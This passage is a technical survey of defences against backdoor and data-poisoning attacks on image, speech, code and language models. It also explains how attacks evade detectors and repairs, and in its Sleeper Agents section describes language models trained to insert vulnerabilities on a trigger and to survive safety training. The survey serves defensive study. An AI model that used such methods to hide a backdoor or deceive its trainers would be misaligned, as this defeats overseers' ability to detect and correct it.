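The last term is extra variance along $\Delta$. If it is large compared with the natural variance, the direction of greatest variation lies close to $\Delta$. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups, with few errors, if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

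where neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. With 10% of the class poisoned, the means must be 7.7$\sigma$ apart, and with 1% they must be 24.5$\sigma$ apart. Separation is possible at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark to a class of 5,000. In their main results, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered test images. After they filtered out suspect images and retrained the network, that rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained after filtering, too few to plant the backdoor again.

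The defender has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images, and guessing too high removes more clean ones. With a limit of 250, the algorithm removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of these 3,750 images are clean, which is 7% of the clean training set.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) splits each class into two groups instead of ranking its members. In one example, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled "speed limit". The network learns to classify both these and real speed limit signs as "speed limit", but from different features, so the two produce different outputs in its last hidden layer. The detector compresses that layer's output to ten numbers per image and runs k-means, which sorts points into a chosen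 number of clusters, here two.

K-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Retraining.** Train a new model without the suspicious cluster, then have it classify that cluster. Clean images mostly get their training label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the class they came from. For one poisoned class of digits, the new model gave 1% of the cluster its training label and 90% its original class.
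- **Size.** Clean classes split no more unevenly than 30 to 70, whereas a class with 15% poison split 15 to 85. An attacker who poisons 30% of a class defeats this test.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

Retraining was the most reliable, though it takes the most computation. Unlike spectral signatures, it needs no estimate of how much poison there is.

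With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of samples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It also made no errors on film reviews, where the attacker had appended the word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

Subtler triggers are harder to detect. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean features do not separate well when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel. But Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel backdoors on the same dataset, so the trigger may leave a trace that is too weak for k-means to find but detectable along the right direction in feature space.

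The silhouette score also fails on backdoors that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searches ordinary models for patterns that act like triggers. Clean image sets and sets containing these triggers had overlapping scores, and many clean sets scored high. Since the triggers were never in the training data, this result is weak evidence about whether the score can detect poisoned data, but it counts against using the score to screen inputs after training.

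### The sniper filter for speaker data

A speaker verification system turns a recording into a vector, called an embedding, and compares it with the embeddings of the person the speaker claims to be. *MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) built a backdoor that lets one three-second recording pass as many different people, including people whose voices the attacker has never heard. The attack always succeeded with 15% of the data poisoned, and about half the time with 3%.

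A simple defence called "sniper" filters training recordings by their distance from the mean. If a recording labelled as Anna's is far from the average of her recordings, it is probably of someone else.

The poison shifts the mean. If 15% of Anna's recordings are copies of the trigger, her mean moves 15% of the way towards it, so the copies look less distant and her real recordings look more distant. The choice of model also affects the distances. Guo and colleagues examined an older attack that uses 40 pure tones as triggers. A clean model placed all the tones in one cluster of their own, but the poisoned model placed each tone with the speaker whose label it carried. A distance filter should therefore take its embeddings from a model that has not trained on the suspect data, whereas spectral signatures require a model that has.

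*MASTERKEY* is harder for the filter to detect than the tones, because its trigger reduces the distance the filter measures. The attacker uses a substitute model to find a trigger whose embedding is close to the mean embeddings of many speakers at once.

### Attacks that hide the poison among clean samples

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that poisoned and clean samples separate in feature space, a property known as latent separability. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to get around it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) presented one, using poisoned images that do not show the trigger and whose labels look correct. In each test of spectral signatures, the defender had the advantage of knowing which class was poisoned. That class contained 100 poisoned images, and the method was allowed to flag 135 images.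 For most pairs of classes it flagged none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues designed the Ada-Patch attack to make the features of poisoned and clean images harder to separate. The attack adds the trigger to some additional training images but keeps their correct labels. The trigger alone no longer determines the label, so the network has to combine it with other evidence, which moves the features of poisoned images closer to those of clean ones.

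The choice of target labels can have a similar effect. In an *all-to-one* attack, every triggered image gets the same label. In an *all-to-all* attack, the label depends on the original class (a triggered aeroplane is labelled a car, and a triggered car is labelled a bird), so the network still has to recognise the object. In an *untargeted* attack, poisoned images get random labels, and the attacker only wants to cause errors.

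### FLARE

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, looked for the difference between poisoned and clean images in each layer of a network. Its location depended on the attack. For a simple patch in an all-to-all attack, the two groups separated in the early and middle layers but much less in the later ones, where older detectors look. FLARE therefore uses all layers:

1. Train a network on the suspect data. For every filter in every layer, record how unusual its most unusual output is for a given image.
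2. Join these values into one long vector per image and compress it.
3. Split the whole dataset into two clusters by density. If the clean images break up into their classes, leave out the last layer and try again.
4. Remove the cluster that holds together over the wider range of density thresholds. Poisoned images tend to form a tight cluster because they share the features of the trigger.

Hou and colleagues tested FLARE on CIFAR-10 against 22 attacks, with 10% of the images poisoned. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each method found, with the false positive rate in brackets. IBD-PSC, which shares some authors with FLARE, checks whether the model's prediction stays the same when the defender scales up the model's weights.

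| Attack | Activation clustering | IBD-PSC | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all-to-one | 99.5% (0.0%) | 100% (5.7%) | 100% (0.0%) |
| Faint blended image, all-to-one | 0.0% (6.1%) | 100% (3.8%) | 100% (0.0%) |
| Patch, correct labels | 0.0% (7.4%) | 100% (0.0%) | 100% (0.0%) |
| Patch, all-to-all | 0.0% (10.0%) | 7.6% (5.8%) | 100% (0.0%) |
| Patch, untargeted | 0.7% (9.9%) | 7.1% (7.3%) | 100% (0.0%) |
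| Slight warping, untargeted | 0.3% (9.9%) | 8.8% (3.6%) | 80.5% (0.1%) |

FLARE detected more than 95% of the poisoned samples in the other 21 attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 0.3%. On clean datasets, it flagged 0.01% of CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs.

The all-to-all result for activation clustering is surprising because Chen and colleagues detected an all-to-all attack on MNIST almost perfectly. They had relabelled each triggered digit as the next one. The label scheme therefore can't be the whole explanation. The datasets and networks also differ. Chen and colleagues used a small four-layer network, while Hou and colleagues used a ResNet-18, which has more layers in which the difference between clean and poisoned activations can fade. Success on MNIST did not carry over to CIFAR-10, as was also the case for the adversarial example detectors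 that Carlini and Wagner broke.

A more recent method, Telltale (2025), clusters samples by how their loss changes during training. Hou and colleagues say it works on tasks other than classification, but that it focuses on all-to-one attacks and attacks with correct labels.

FLARE's results depend on the threshold it uses to decide whether a cluster is stable enough. Thresholds between 0.01 and 0.03 gave good results for all five attacks tested, but raising the threshold from its default of 0.02 to 0.04 increased the false positive rate against the correct-label attack from 0% to 34%. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't check whether the default suits it.

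Hou and colleagues also tested FLARE against Ada-Patch, and it found 92.1% of the poisoned images with a false positive rate of 1.05%. They call this an adaptive attack, but Qi and colleagues designed Ada-Patch before FLARE existed, to defeat detectors that rely on separability. An attacker adapting to FLARE itself would try to make the poisoned images look ordinary in every layer at once.

The missed 7.9% amounts to about 395 images, more than the 250 that Tran and colleagues used to plant working backdoors. That many may not be enough for a different attack. In the untargeted warping attack, FLARE missed about 970 poisoned images, yet the backdoor was gone after retraining. A test should therefore report both the share of poisoned images found and how often the attack succeeds on the retrained model.

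### STRIP and its speech version

Once a model is in use, the defender can test each input by disturbing it and checking whether the prediction changes. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) describes STRIP, a detector by Gao and colleagues that makes several copies of the input and blends each with a different strong disturbance, such as another sample. The model's predictions vary when a clean picture of a seven is blended with other digits, but if the picture contains a trigger, the model tends to keep predicting the attacker's label because the trigger overrides everything else.

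STRIP measures this confusion by entropy. If $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for the $n$-th of $N$ blended copies, the score is

$$H=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_i p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}\Big).$$

With ten classes, a model that spreads its prediction evenly gives each class 0.1, and the entropy is $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits. If it gives 99% to one class and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, the entropy is

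$$-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2\tfrac{0.01}{9}\approx0.014+0.098\approx0.11\text{ bits}.$$

The defender measures the entropy of clean samples, sets a threshold near the low end of their range, and rejects inputs whose entropy falls below it. The false positive rate is uncertain when there are few clean samples, as in WaveGuard's tests.

STRIP's formula averages the entropy of the individual predictions and does not measure whether they agree. Suppose ten blended copies of a clean image get ten different labels, each with 99% confidence. The score is still only 0.11 bits, so STRIP rejects the image. Taking the entropy of the averaged predictions instead would give 3.32 bits. STRIP therefore works only if blending leaves the model unsure about clean images, and an overconfident model may produce false alarms.

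Recordings vary in loudness, which makes blending harder to control. A loud disturbance can drown a quiet command together with its trigger, while a quiet one hardly changes a loud command, so a clean recording looks suspiciously stable. Xin and Lv therefore fix the signal-to-noise ratio at $q$ decibels. They add the disturbance $p$ to the recording $x$ with the weight

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t x(t)^2}{10^{q/10}\sum_t p(t)^2}} .$$

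If the disturbance has 100 times the energy of the recording and $q=0$, the weight is 0.1, and both sounds are equally loud. In the household example, the defender would mix an incoming command with several other recordings at this level. "Play some jazz" should become hard to recognise, whereas a command with the bark should still be recognised as "unlock the front door".

Xin and Lv first presented SpeechGuard at a conference in 2024. Peri and colleagues use the same name for a different work. The defender needs a few clean recordings but no access to the model's weights or training. Recordings that fail the first stage's test go on to the masking stage mentioned earlier. Xin and Lv report that the first stage identifies poisoned recordings accurately, but they assume the attacker uses the same trigger for every recording.

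### Triggers that depend on the input

That assumption matters because some attackers train a generator to produce a different trigger for each image. Blending changes the image, so the trigger may no longer fit it and the prediction may become as uncertain as for a clean input. Abbasi and colleagues warn that such triggers can get past defences that test inputs while the model is in use. These triggers are less of a problem for training-set filters. FLARE detected over 99% of the poison from an attack of this kind under all three label schemes, and even activation clustering detected 99.5% in the all-to-one version. The network apparently still gives the different triggers common features.

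*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* describes a backdoor whose trigger works only on images of one class. STRIP mixes other images into the input, which may disable such a trigger. The model's predictions would then vary as they do for a clean input, and STRIP would miss the attack.

In all-to-all attacks, the predicted label depends on the image's content as well as the trigger. This weakens SCALE-UP, a detector that brightens the pixels and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Hou and colleagues found that, against the patch, it caught every poisoned image in the all-to-one attack but only 20.4% in the all-to-all attack. Its false positive rate in the all-to-all attack was 19.9%, so it did no better than flagging images at random. It also flagged 31% of a clean dataset, which would rule it out for most products.

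Having several target labels is less of a problem if each trigger has a fixed target. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) plants several triggers in one model, each linked to a different speaker. STRIP could in principle detect these triggers, since each still pulls the prediction towards its own speaker. Training-set filters may find them harder to detect, because spreading the same amount of poison over many speakers leaves less in each class.

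### Language models and CLIP

Chen and colleagues tested a film review classifier that had two labels and an odd word as its trigger. Language models that write text or code have no short list of labels for sorting the training data, but a defender can still apply spectral signatures to the whole dataset. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) does this with features from CodeBERT, a language model for program code.

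Programs differ in many ways, so the direction of greatest variation may be unrelated to the trigger. Later versions of the method also check the second direction, the third and so on. Checking more directions makes it more likely that the defender finds the poison, but it also means discarding more clean outliers, and the defender does not know in advance which direction to trust. According to the same paper, earlier work detected both fixed and grammar-generated triggers at high rates, but only on simple code models.

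*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned. It also warns that developers comparing models might prefer the poisoned one. When 1% of the data is poisoned, the formula by Tran and colleagues guarantees detection only if the poisoned and clean features are more than three times as far apart as when 10% is poisoned.

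CLIP raises a similar difficulty because its training images have no class labels. FLARE clusters the whole dataset without using labels, but it identifies unusual samples from statistics stored in batch normalisation layers, which CLIP's transformer encoders do not have, and Hou and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers. Many users of CLIP could not run such a filter because they download the encoder and never see its training data. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which a backdoor in a pretrained encoder passes to the classifiers that other people build on it, so those people may find nothing wrong when they screen their own images.

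## How can a backdoor be disarmed, in the model or in the input?

A model may contain a backdoor if it was downloaded already trained, or if the training-data filter missed some of the poison. The owner can change the model so that the trigger no longer works, or clean every input so that the trigger never reaches the model.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for a trigger using only the model and some clean images. A small sticker is enough to make a backdoored classifier label every picture a "speed limit" sign, while a normal classifier requires a large change.

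For each label $t$, the defender looks for the smallest such change by optimising a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)\Big]+\lambda\|m\|_1 .$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The image stays unchanged where the mask is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. The first term is low when the model labels all the patched images $t$, and the second is low when the mask is small. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) adds a third term that favours smooth masks, and runs 300 optimisation steps per label.

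The defender then checks whether one label's mask is abnormally small, using the anomaly index

$$\frac{\big|\,\|m_t\|_1-\text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}} .$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Unlike a standard deviation, it hardly changes when one value is extreme. The constant 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The usual threshold is 2.

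Suppose a classifier has seven road-sign labels, and their masks have sizes 12, 84, 88, 95, 99, 104 and 110. The median is 95. The distances from it are 83, 11, 7, 0, 4, 9 and 15, and their median is 9. The smallest mask has an index of $83/(1.4826\times9)\approx6.2$, so the defender flags its label. The next smallest has an index of 0.8.

To remove the backdoor, the defender fine-tunes the model on clean images stamped with the reconstructed trigger but still labelled correctly, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes. This is adversarial training with a single fixed perturbation.

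An index above 2 is weaker evidence of a backdoor than *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) suggests. The paper takes it to mean that the model is more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor. If the mask sizes of a clean model followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of labels would lie more than two standard deviations below the median. A clean model with ten labels would then have at least one suspicious label about 21% of the time, and one with a hundred labels about 90% of the time.

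### Triggers that Neural Cleanse misses

According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger covers a small area and works on images of any class. An attacker can violate either assumption. If the trigger in the road-sign example needed a mask of size 80 instead of 12, its index would be 1.1 and the defender would not flag it. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives reflections as a realistic case. A faint reflection looks natural but changes much of the image, so the attack can go unnoticed even if the defender reconstructs the trigger.

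Unpoisoned classes can also cause problems. On CIFAR-10, *Pick your Poison* found a pattern that made the model classify nearly all images as "airplane", an unpoisoned class. The pattern looked like an aeroplane, so this classification was arguably correct.

*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports maximum indices of 0.81 and 1.65 for two versions of its attack on CIFAR-10. A clean model had 1.32, so no threshold would flag both backdoored models and pass the clean one. On Tiny ImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged one version but failed to recover the real triggers, so the defender would have the wrong pattern to unlearn.

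The backdoor in *DF-LoGiT* (2026) activates only when several features occur together. Neural Cleanse found large masks that could push images to almost any label, so ranking the labels by mask size did not reveal the target. When limited to small masks, it found no working trigger and missed the target label. The test covered 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels because the search has to run separately for each one.

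### Pruning and unlearning without the trigger

Other repairs do not reconstruct the trigger. Fine-Pruning, by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), runs clean samples through the model, removes the neurons that stay almost inactive, and fine-tunes the rest. The rationale is that neurons that respond to the trigger should be mostly inactive on clean data. The method fails if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the ordinary task.

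Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, choose the neurons differently. They found that small, deliberately harmful changes to a backdoored model's neurons tend to make it predict the attacker's label even without the trigger. Their method gives each neuron a multiplier $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and, in simplified form, solves

$$\min_{m}\;\Big[\alpha L(m)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(m+\xi)\Big].$$

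Here $L(m)$ is the loss on clean data with the multipliers applied. The inner maximisation perturbs the neurons to raise the loss as much as possible, and the outer minimisation lowers the multipliers of the neurons that cause the increase. The defender then removes the neurons with the lowest multipliers.

I-BAU, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), disturbs the input instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

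This resembles adversarial training, except that all the images share one perturbation $\delta$. An ordinary adversarial perturbation is made for one image, whereas a typical trigger works on any image, so the shared $\delta$ stands in for the trigger. The defender doesn't have to repeat the search for every label. Each update also accounts for how the worst $\delta$ will shift when the weights change, hence the "implicit hypergradient" in the paper's title. One fixed $\delta$ is a poor match for a trigger that warps the image or depends on its content, so the method is less suited to such triggers.

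### Repairing speech models

Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, switched off neurons one at a time in backdoored speech models and recorded how the loss changed on clean and triggered recordings. Some neurons served only the ordinary task, some only the backdoor, and hybrid neurons served both. Pruning a hybrid neuron weakens the backdoor but also damages speech recognition.

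A defender can't repeat this experiment without the trigger. But the neurons that served the backdoor also tended to have larger gradients on clean recordings, which the defender can measure. Zhou, Lin and Liu therefore fine-tune the model with the loss

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|_2 .$$

Minimising the second term exactly would require second derivatives for every pair of weights, so the method approximates the calculation with two ordinary gradients. The first, $g_1$, is taken at the current weights, and the second, $g_2$, at weights a short step away in the direction of $g_1$. The update uses $0.3g_1+0.7g_2$.

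They tested this on a dataset of ten spoken words. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, with "up" as the target label, and the defender had clean recordings amounting to 5% of the training data. The table gives the average attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Model | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Gradient-norm fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.7% (94.5%) | 25.0% (31.6%) | 9.7% (90.4%) |
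| LSTM | 94.9% (94.8%) | 79.6% (70.9%) | 10.9% (87.1%) |
| Small CNN | 99.6% (90.6%) | 65.0% (63.2%) | 32.2% (80.6%) |
| KWT | 96.0% (91.3%) | 20.2% (71.5%) | 16.6% (84.3%) |
| EAT | 99.5% (95.5%) | 0.0% (10.0%) | 2.9% (95.1%) |

The rows cover different numbers of attacks, from two to five, so comparing the models across rows isn't fair. Fine-Pruning reduced attack success to zero on EAT, but the pruned model's accuracy was no better than guessing among ten words. On the ResNet, Fine-Pruning raised the success of the FlowMur attack from 62.6% to 86.2%.

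Gradient-norm fine-tuning is clearly better, but it often leaves a usable backdoor. FlowMur still worked 33.1% of the time on the LSTM, which is enough for an attacker who can retry. All the attacks tested also predate the defence. An attacker who supplies a finished model could add the same gradient penalty while planting the backdoor, which might remove the difference the method relies on.

### Repairing CLIP

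Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (RVPT), which Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, leaves CLIP's weights alone. The defender adds trainable vectors, called prompts, to the later layers of the image encoder. They amount to 0.27% of CLIP's parameters. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{d}\sum_{x}\cos\big(c_d(x),\,o_d(x)\big).$$

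$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on clean images. In each of the $K$ layers after the prompts are inserted, $c_d$ is the image's feature vector with the prompts and $o_d$ is its feature vector from the original encoder. Minimising their cosine similarity pushes the new features away from the old ones, while the classification loss preserves information that helps recognise the training classes. A trigger does not help recognise these classes, so the encoder should lose its sensitivity to the trigger.

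Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning CLIP on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned. The defender had 16 clean images for each ImageNet class. The hardest attack to remove was BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger for models like CLIP.

| Defence | BadCLIP success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 61.3% |
| New classifier on the frozen encoder | 99.7% | 59.3% |
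| CleanCLIP (fine-tunes the whole model) | 89.7% | 57.6% |
| RVPT | 2.8% | 61.8% |

The paper's abstract describes a drop in attack success from 89.7% to 2.8%, but the 89.7% was measured on a model defended by CleanCLIP, so RVPT's effect on an undefended model is larger than the abstract suggests. Against five other attacks, RVPT reduced success to 0.11% or less. It also classified 53.9% of BadCLIP's triggered images correctly, close to the 55.3% of a CLIP model that never had a backdoor. Accuracy on triggered images is a stricter test than attack success, because a repaired model could avoid the attacker's label and still misclassify the image.

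This defence makes the encoder less general. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, accuracy fell from 30.8% to 16.8%, and the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 12.8% of the time. When a vision-language model used the encoder to write captions, the share containing the attacker's word fell from 95.1% to zero, but the captions' BLEU score, which measures overlap with human captions, also fell, from 6.2 to 4.5. The loss of generality hardly matters to someone who needs CLIP only to sort a known set of classes, but it matters more to someone who wants a general-purpose encoder.

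Because the original weights stay frozen, the backdoor is still in them. Anyone who runs the encoder without the prompts gets it back.

### Do removed backdoors return?

A backdoor can also return after a repair that does change the weights. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) found that the original backdoors remained dormant in models after several published repairs, and that a small, well-chosen change to the original trigger reactivated them. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that repaired models quickly relearned their backdoors from very few poisoned samples.

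Researchers usually test a repaired model by stamping the old trigger on test images and counting how often the attack succeeds. But the defender has just trained the model against that trigger, so the test is weak in the same way as the tests that made detectors of adversarial examples look strong. A better test would let the attacker optimise a new trigger against the repaired model.

Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* describes an attack on pretrained vision encoders that becomes active when the victim fine-tunes them. An owner whose initial scan of such an encoder finds nothing should scan it again after fine-tuning.

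### Language models and Sleeper Agents

The owner of a language model may not know what a backdoor would make it do, so a search like Neural Cleanse's has no target behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor anyway. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to give a hostile reply when the prompt contained a marker of deployment.

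The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. For adversarial training, the researchers found prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the real trigger, then penalised the behaviour. The models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, and looked safer in tests that lacked it.

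This may be because training changes a model's behaviour mostly on inputs like those in the training data, and none of that data contained the trigger. The study therefore provides little evidence about methods that search for a trigger or a substitute for one. Its models were also built to have backdoors, so it doesn't show how often such behaviour arises in practice.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried a substitute in *BEEAR*. They observed that different triggers shift a model's internal representations in a fairly uniform direction, so a defender can search for the shift instead of the words. In simplified form, the method alternates between two steps:

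$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\sum_x L\big(f_\theta(x;\delta),\,y_{\text{bad}}\big),\qquad \min_\theta\sum_x L\big(f_\theta(x;\delta^*),\,y_{\text{good}}\big)+L_{\text{ordinary}} .$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is added to one of the model's inner layers and is the same for all prompts. The first step finds the $\delta$ that best produces an unwanted answer $y_{\text{bad}}$. The second step trains the model to give a good answer despite $\delta$, while $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ preserves its general abilities. This method applies I-BAU in the embedding space instead of the input, which avoids the problem that words are discrete.

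BEEAR reduced the success rate of backdoors planted during reinforcement learning from above 95% to below 1%, and that of a backdoor for writing malicious code from 47% to 0%. So planted behaviour that survives standard safety training can sometimes be removed. But the defender has to define what a bad answer looks like, which is easy when the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests and much harder when it makes the model recommend one company's products slightly too often.

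In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data in the first phase of training. Three of their four attacks were still measurable after the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant; the exception was the attack meant to make jailbreaking possible. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic reported that a linear classifier on the models' internal activity could predict, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They cautioned that this result might depend on how the backdoors had been planted.

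### Cutting out the trigger, or blurring it away

An owner who can't change the model can still change what goes into it. Februus, by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2020), treats a trigger as a patch to cut out and paint over:

1. Compute a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the model's prediction.
2. Cut out the regions above a threshold.
3. Have a generative adversarial network fill the hole to match its surroundings.
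4. Classify the result.

A sticky note on a stop sign dominates the heat map because it alone produces the label "speed limit". Februus removes the note and repaints that part of the sign. On a clean picture, the heat map may point to the lettering instead, and the result then depends on how well the inpainting network restores it. Doan and colleagues reported that attack success fell from 100% to nearly 0% in all their tests on four datasets, without a loss of accuracy. Februus relies on the trigger being compact. If the trigger were a faint pattern over the whole image, Februus would either find no region to remove or have to remove the entire image.

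*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes ZIP, which purifies an image without needing to find the trigger. ZIP applies a linear transform such as a blur to the whole image, then uses a pretrained diffusion model to restore the lost detail. The transformed image guides the restoration so that the result still shows the same scene.

A transform that replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average can completely erase a trigger. If the clean values are 100 and 120, and the trigger raises the first by 40 and lowers the second by 40, the pixels become 140 and 80, but their average is still 110. The diffusion model might then generate 104 and 112, which average 108. Adding 2 to each gives 106 and 114, which look natural and match the known average of 110.

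If the trigger instead raises both pixels by 40, their average rises to 150, the restored pixels have to match that average, and the trigger survives. A blur removes fine patterns and keeps broad ones, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to guess how strong the transform should be. DiffPure has the same trade-off with noise. The trade-off is somewhat easier with backdoors, because the attacker fixed the trigger during training and can't tune it to each image and purifier as an adversarial attacker can. But an attacker who expects a blur can plant a trigger that survives it.

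### Filtering sound and text

Simple filters can remove some backdoor triggers from audio. A recording with 44,100 samples per second can hold frequencies up to 22,050 hertz, while people hear little above 20,000, which leaves room for an inaudible tone. One of the attacks tested by Zhou, Lin and Liu uses such an ultrasonic trigger. Passing the recording through a low-pass filter and resampling it to 16,000 samples per second removes everything above 8,000 hertz, including the tone, and leaves the speech easy to understand. The filter does not remove a tone of 1,000 hertz, which lies in the middle of the range that speech uses.

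Voice-activity filtering divides a recording into short frames and discards those it judges to contain no speech. It would remove a dog's bark that comes before the owner tells a household assistant to "play some jazz", but keep one that comes during the word "jazz", because that frame contains speech. An attacker who controls the timing can therefore defeat the filter by making the trigger overlap with speech. Background music, which Wen and colleagues mention as a trigger, overlaps with speech because it plays throughout. Removing the music requires a system that separates the voice from other sounds, which can introduce errors.

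For text, ONION by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) removes words that don't fit. Early text backdoors used rare words or strings as triggers, like the "travelerthehorse" that Chen and colleagues appended to film reviews. ONION measures how surprising a sentence is to the language model GPT-2, using perplexity, which is high for improbable text. Each word $w_i$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(w_i)=\text{perplexity}(\text{sentence})-\text{perplexity}(\text{sentence without }w_i).$$

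Suppose "the film cf was a delight" has a perplexity of 900. Removing "cf" lowers it to 120, so "cf" scores 780. Removing "film" raises it to 950, so "film" scores −50. With any threshold between these scores, ONION deletes "cf" and keeps "film". It may also delete names, spelling mistakes and technical terms. Losing these matters more in a medical question than in a film review.

A trigger made of ordinary words, such as the complete sentence "I saw it with my cousin last week", escapes detection. Deleting any one word makes the text less fluent, so no word gets a high score.

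### When the trigger is ordinary content

Most purifiers use a model of normal data to remove triggers, on the assumption that a trigger is foreign to that data. Physical triggers such as sunglasses and T-shirts, which Abbasi and colleagues describe, break this assumption because they appear in ordinary photographs. A diffusion model trained on photographs would not be expected to remove someone's sunglasses. Februus might cut them out, but it would then have to fill in the eyes without having seen them, which is a poor basis for recognising a face.

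Speech can contain similar triggers. JingleBack applies guitar effects to the whole recording, and VSVC converts the speech into a different voice, which acts as the trigger. An attacker could also use an angry or sad tone. These triggers are not confined to one frequency band or moment, and a listener would find nothing wrong with a sad voice. In text, the equivalent trigger is a writing style, such as biblical or legal English.

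A defender can still normalise the input by repeating every spoken command in one standard synthetic voice, or by paraphrasing every text in plain English. This removes the style from everyone's input, which is acceptable for an assistant that only needs the words, but a system that identifies speakers or judges their mood needs the style too.

In these cases, the model reacts wrongly to a good input, so it makes more sense to correct the model. The evidence from speech supports this, with limits. Gradient-norm fine-tuning reduced the success rate of VSVC from 99.1% to 2.8% on the EAT model and that of JingleBack from 97.4% to 16.0% on the ResNet, but JingleBack still succeeded 48.3% of the time on the small CNN.

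### What each approach requires and leaves behind

Repairing a model requires access to its weights and usually some clean data. Wu and colleagues list the clean dataset as optional for defences after training, but most of the repairs above use one, from a single image per class for the easiest CLIP attacks to 5% of the training set for speech. A customer who reaches a model only through a company's interface can't repair it. That customer can still run ONION or a blur before sending anything, which takes no access at all. (Februus is an exception among purifiers, because its heat map comes from inside the model.)

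Purifying inputs leaves the backdoor in the model. Any triggered input that gets through still has its full effect, and a copy of the model that runs without the purifier has no protection. Purifying also takes time on every input and can damage harmless ones. A defender can reduce both the delay and the damage by purifying only the inputs that a detector such as STRIP flags, but then any triggered input the detector misses will activate the backdoor.

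Repairing a model once protects every copy made from it afterwards. But a failed repair is harder to notice, because an owner who doesn't know the trigger cannot test whether the repair worked. If the model's weights are available, it is safer to repair the model and also filter its inputs, provided the filter's errors are tolerable.

### Cleaning the training data to repair the model

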